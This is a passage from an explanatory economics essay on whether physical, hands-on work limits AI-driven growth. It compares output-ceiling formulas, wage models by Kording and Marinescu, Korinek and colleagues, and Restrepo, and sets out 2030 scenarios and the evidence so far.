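| Earnings in manual occupations, 2023 | 30% | Kording and Marinescu |
| Workers who do not use a keyboard, 2023 | 34.0% | Kording and Marinescu |
| Workers outside cognitive occupations, 2025 | 37.6% | Korinek and colleagues |
| Workers in manual occupations | 44% | Kording and Marinescu |

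Manual workers make up 44% of employment but receive 30% of earnings, so on average they earn a little over half as much as everyone else. Growth models weight work by what it costs, so the 30% figure is more relevant to them. Labour receives about 60% of US income, so manual workers' pay is roughly 18% of GDP. The Second Thoughts estimate of more than a quarter of GDP is probably higher because it covers whole industries, including their machines, profits and office staff.

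Classifying whole occupations as cognitive or manual hides a lot of physical work. Korinek and colleagues count nurses, teachers and shop assistants as cognitive workers, although AI on a computer can't turn a patient over or restock a shelf. Kording and Marinescu classify work as physical if someone has to be present, however much thought it takes, so they include surgery and classroom teaching. Manual jobs also include some computer work. If 44% of workers are in manual occupations and only 34% of all workers never use a keyboard, then at least 10% of all workers, or nearly a quarter of those in manual jobs, use one at least sometimes.

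Splitting jobs into tasks could therefore move the estimate either way. Let $x$ be the share of cognitive workers' time that requires a body, and $y$ the share of other workers' time that AI could take over through a computer. With the split used by Korinek and colleagues, the physical share of working time is

$$0.624\,x + 0.376\,(1-y)$$

If $x$ is 10% and $y$ is 30%, the physical share is 33%. If $x$ is 30% and $y$ is 10%, it is 53%. These values are illustrative, and current use of AI is a poor guide to the real ones because it reflects what people have tried rather than what is possible. Korinek and colleagues use a measure that counts tasks with significant use of Claude. By that measure, AI already features in 22% of the work in cognitive occupations and 1% of the work in other occupations.

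The share of work that needs people shrinks further if AI directs human hands. Suppose a boiler repair takes an hour of diagnosis and two hours of work with tools. An AI that watched through the technician's headset and diagnosed the fault immediately would cut the job to two hours, so each technician could do 50% more repairs. If a third of the time in all manual jobs were thinking that AI could do, the share would fall from 44% to about 29%. Forethought's suggestion that AI direction could raise physical output tenfold is much harder to justify this way. If hands worked no faster and the number of people in physical jobs didn't rise greatly, hands-on work would have to take up only a tenth of the time in those jobs now.

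Instructions from an AI would also change who could do the work. A former accountant following them through an earpiece might manage a repair that used to require years of training. That would ease a shortage of technicians but also hold down their pay.

### Why slow work limits growth

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast-growing productivity, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones, such as many services, take up more of it. When food became cheap, people did not eat proportionally more. Aghion, Jones and Jones conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

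Economists call such essential tasks weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of the O-ring, a rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Computers show the same effect on a larger scale. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which draws on Jones's work, a desktop machine now has about 100 million times as much computing power as the best computers of the early 1970s. People's productivity has risen far less, and average US income has kept growing at about 2% a year.

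A standard formula shows how far unlimited cognitive work could take an economy. Let $P$ be physical output and $I$ cognitive output, both equal to 1 today, and let $\tau$ be the weight of physical output. Total output is

$$Y = \left[\tau P^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\tau)\, I^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The constant $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of output can replace the other. At zero, the economy needs them in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes

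$$Y = \frac{1}{0.5/P + 0.5/I}$$

If physical output stays at 1, doubling cognitive output raises total economic output to 1.33, and multiplying it by ten raises the total to 1.82. As cognitive output grows without limit, the second term in the denominator approaches zero and the total approaches 2, double its starting level.

For any elasticity $\sigma$ below 1, the ceiling is $\tau^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$. With an elasticity of 0.8 and equal weights ($\tau = 0.5$), the ceiling is $0.5^{-4} = 16$, eight times as high as before. If the elasticity is 1 or above, there is no ceiling.

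| Elasticity | Total output with ten times the cognitive output (equal weights) | Ceiling, equal weights | Ceiling, physical weight of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 6.1 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 16 | 123 |
| 1 | 3.2 | None | None |

The elasticity affects the ceiling on output far more than the early gains. Across the table, ten times the cognitive output raises total output by between 20% and 220%, while the ceilings range from barely above today's output to no limit. The first decade of growth might therefore not show which estimate of the elasticity is right.

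Published estimates differ a good deal. Jones calculates that replacing all cognitive labour, which he takes to be half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19%, which matches the formula with an elasticity of 0.2. Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.5 and note that other estimates fall both below and above 1. Cognitive labour accounts for about 37% of costs in their model, so the same calculation gives a gain of 60%, three times Jones's figure even though the share of the economy is smaller.

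Kording and Marinescu set the elasticity between physical and cognitive output at 0.6 but acknowledge that nobody has measured it directly. They borrow the figure from studies of machines and workers in US manufacturing. It may be too high for an economy without capable robots, because those studies partly reflect firms shifting tasks from workers to machines, which would not be possible in much physical work.

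Physical output would also rise, since displaced office workers could take physical jobs. With Kording and Marinescu's settings for the physical sector, raising its share of the workforce from 30% to 100% increases physical output by only about 70%, because more than three times as many people would share the same trucks and tools. That would still raise the ceiling in the worked example from 2 to 3.4.

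### Three models of wages in physical work

Aghion, Jones and Jones do not distinguish physical tasks from cognitive ones. Their economy needs a long list of tasks, and capital does the automated ones while people do the rest. A robot is simply capital that has taken over another task. If $\beta$ is the automated share of tasks, $K$ the amount of capital and $L$ the amount of labour, the ratio of capital's income to labour's is

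$$\frac{\text{capital's income}}{\text{labour's income}} = \left(\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\right)^{1/\sigma}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{-(1-\sigma)/\sigma}$$

Automation raises the ratio of capital's income to labor's. Building more machines lowers it, because automated goods become cheaper and people spend a smaller share of their income on them. If the elasticity of substitution between goods is 0.5, raising the automated share of goods from half to three quarters multiplies the ratio by nine, and a ninefold increase in capital per worker returns it to its original level.

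In one simulation, a constant fraction of the remaining tasks becomes automated each year. Output grows steadily and wages rise with it. Labour still receives about two thirds of income, even when people do almost none of the original tasks. If the last human tasks were physical, workers such as plumbers would be very well paid.

But growth continues in that simulation only because automation does too. If automation stopped at physical work, extra machines would add less and less, and growth would eventually depend on other technical progress. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in productivity between then and 2023 would not have happened. The figure is rough, because they used ChatGPT's research tool to work out which tasks firms had automated and when.

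Kording and Marinescu treat the two kinds of work separately. AI can take over all the cognitive tasks, while the stock of physical machines stays fixed in their main simulation. They justify the contrast with prices. The cost of a given AI task halves about every six months, while the average industrial robot fell from more than \$100,000 to about \$20,000 between 1995 and 2025, which is a halving every 13 years. Workers can move freely between the two sectors, so everybody earns the same wage, $w$. If $b$ is the share of workers in physical jobs, their baseline implies that between any two dates before full automation

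$$\frac{w_1}{w_0} = \left(\frac{Y_1/Y_0}{b_1/b_0}\right)^{1/\sigma}$$

Wages rise if output grows by a larger percentage than the physical workforce does. Suppose the share of workers doing physical work rises from 30% to 45%, an increase of half. Wages then rise by about 11% if output grows by 60%, but fall by about 11% if it grows by only 40%.

In Kording and Marinescu's baseline, wages first rise and then fall as office workers crowd into physical jobs, but this result is sensitive to the model's assumptions. They chose the weight on physical output, 0.2, to illustrate this pattern, and with a weight of 0.35 wages rise throughout. With an elasticity of 0.5, wages end up higher than they started, and with 0.9 they end up far lower. A higher elasticity makes it easier to do without physical goods and services, so the economy gains more from AI but has less need for the people who provide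 them. If the amount of AI doubles every six months during the transition, wages also rise throughout and then level off.

Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) assumes that robots don't lag behind. Computers will eventually be able to do all valuable work, including physical work by controlling machines, and the supply of computing keeps growing. The paper separates bottleneck work, such as energy and logistics, which an economy needs in order to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and crafts, which can stay fixed without holding back the rest of the economy. Under these assumptions, computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them.

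A worker's pay then can't stay above the cost of the computing that would replace them. If a machine could do an hour of roofing for \$15, including its energy, nobody would pay a roofer \$20 for long. Wages stay above zero because computing remains scarce, and total wages are higher than before AGI, as long as no other scarce resource, such as land, limits output. But output keeps growing while wages don't, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

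Restrepo's account of the transition fits an economy where robots lag. When automation is held back by the lack of a method rather than a lack of computing power, people whose tasks nobody can yet automate earn a large premium, and they lose it abruptly once a machine can do the last of those tasks. An electrician might earn very high wages for ten years and then take a sudden pay cut.

| Model | Robots | Pay in physical work |
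|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues | Ordinary capital, which keeps taking over tasks but never all of them | Rises with output |
| Kording and Marinescu | Scarce and slow to improve | Rises, then falls as office workers arrive; other settings give a steady rise |
| Restrepo | Eventually able to do everything | High until robots can do the work, then limited by the cost of replacing the worker |

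The models differ mainly in when physical workers lose out. In Restrepo's model, an electrician loses out to machines, whereas in Kording and Marinescu's this happens earlier, when former accountants compete for the same work. The same electrician could face both kinds of competition.

### Scenarios for 2030 and the evidence so far

Korinek and colleagues estimate what the early years might look like if AI does only cognitive work, robots make no rapid advances, and workers find it hard to change occupation. Their scenarios for 2030 differ in how much AI can do, how widely firms use it, and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives the unemployment rates for the two larger scenarios.

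| Scenario for 2030, compared with no AI | GDP | Cognitive wages | Other wages | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | +1.6% | +0.4% | +1.1% | 0.1 points higher |
| Substantial | +8.3% | −0.3% | +5.9% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | +32.4% | −11.5% | +33.6% | Nearly 12% |

Wages for physical work rise in every scenario Korinek and colleagues model, and by a third in the most extreme one. Much of that gain depends on how hard it is for office workers to switch to physical jobs. Once everyone has adjusted, all workers in the model earn the same wage again, so the premium is temporary even if robots never improve. It would end sooner if AI could talk a beginner through a wiring job. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and they stop at 2030 largely because they leave out robotics.

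Little of this is visible yet. Korinek and colleagues describe the effects on the US labour market so far as relatively muted. Anthropic (2026) reports weaker employment growth among entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* reports that prominent economists surveyed by the Wall Street Journal were split almost evenly on whether AI is already reducing employment. Experts do not expect an abrupt change either. In each group the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed, the median forecast is for GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in official and private forecasts.

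In Kording and Marinescu's model, automation can lower wages only if the share of workers in physical jobs rises, so that share is a better sign to watch. They cite estimates that AI has, if anything, slightly reduced the share in less exposed occupations such as food preparation, because firms that don't use AI grow more slowly. On that evidence, workers have not begun to crowd into physical jobs. Sales of industrial robots are flat and humanoids are still few, so robots are not quickly filling those jobs either.

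### Why the stopping point could move

A firm automates a task when a machine can do it more cheaply than a person, so higher wages for physical work would make more tasks worth automating. A \$100,000 robot that does one person's work and recoups its price in two and a half years at today's wages would do so in less than two if wages rose by a third, as in the extreme scenario. American manual workers earn about \$5 trillion a year, roughly 18% of GDP, which gives some idea of the potential market for robots that could do their jobs.

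High wages would most encourage the automation of tasks that robots can already do, but at too high a price. They would help less with tasks that no robot does reliably, because automating those would first require spending on research, data and better robot hands. If many office workers moved into physical jobs and pushed wages down, as in Kording and Marinescu's baseline, the incentive to automate those jobs would weaken just as AI finished automating office work.

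Jones and Tonetti simulate how automation might continue when it also speeds up research. If AI follows the pattern of past automation, US growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, but only once the last weak links are gone. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor considers even the fast case too slow. Growth in that case is 13% in 2040, but Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner and growth to be at least 30%. The disagreement about growth is therefore partly about when robots will arrive.

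Companies can also redesign work to suit simpler machines. A combine harvester replaced dozens of people who threshed grain by hand, without copying their movements. Lifts stopped needing operators when they got buttons. Warehouses have adopted shelves and packaging that suit robots. A job may therefore be automated earlier than forecast if the forecast is based on when a robot could do it the way a person does.

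Designing a new building for automation is easier than refitting an old one. A hotel chain could design bathrooms that clean themselves, but replacing its existing bathrooms would take a long time. If firms refitted 5% of workplaces a year, half would still be unchanged after ten years. Private homes would probably take longer, because no single owner would save enough labour to justify the cost.

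Digital services can replace some physical ones. For example, a patient can describe a rash over video without travelling to a clinic. In the formula, such changes raise the elasticity and therefore the ceiling on output. But they have limits. Kording and Marinescu cite evidence that pupils did significantly worse in districts that taught online during the pandemic. They also suggest that governments could protect wages during the transition by taxing digital substitutes for in-person work, though this would reduce growth somewhat.

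Law can stop automation even where the machines work, for example by requiring a licensed electrician to sign off the wiring in a new house. Customers can also stop it, though Restrepo doubts they often will. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI could match the best in the world, knew them perfectly and was available at any hour. His argument is persuasive for medical diagnosis, where people mostly want to get well, but weaker for a concert or a funeral, where people come partly for the presence of others.

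How much such choices would slow growth depends on whether the protected work is a bottleneck. Suppose law and preference kept 5% of the economy in human hands, its output never grew, and everything else became unlimited. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, total output could rise twentyfold. With 0.2, it would only roughly double. A country that insisted on human waiters would probably give up very little growth, because diners could spend their money on other things. If it insisted on human crews for every repair to the power grid, the number of electricians could limit how many data centres and factories it ran.
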